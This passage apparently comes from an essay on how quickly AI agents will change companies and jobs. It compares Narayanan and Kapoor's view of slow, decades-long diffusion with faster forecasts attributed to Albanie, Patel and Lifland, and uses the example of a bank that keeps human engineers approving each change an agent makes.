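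Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will take decades to transform the economy. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks.

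On this view, experienced staff could keep their jobs for a long time because of their authority, even without much of an advantage in knowledge. A bank might have an agent that knows the billing system better than any engineer and still require an engineer to approve each change, because regulators insist on it or because the bank hasn't reorganized its work.

Watching a company that has recorded nearly everything and connected its agents to all of it could help distinguish these views. Albanie's argument implies that the agents should improve abruptly. Patel would expect a modest improvement until models learn better from experience. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the company to take years to change how it works, even if the agents did improve. Lifland and colleagues would expect the agents to need the company's people less with each new model. On their dates, the whole transition could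 take about as long as the 8 to 15 months that an insider's speed is worth.
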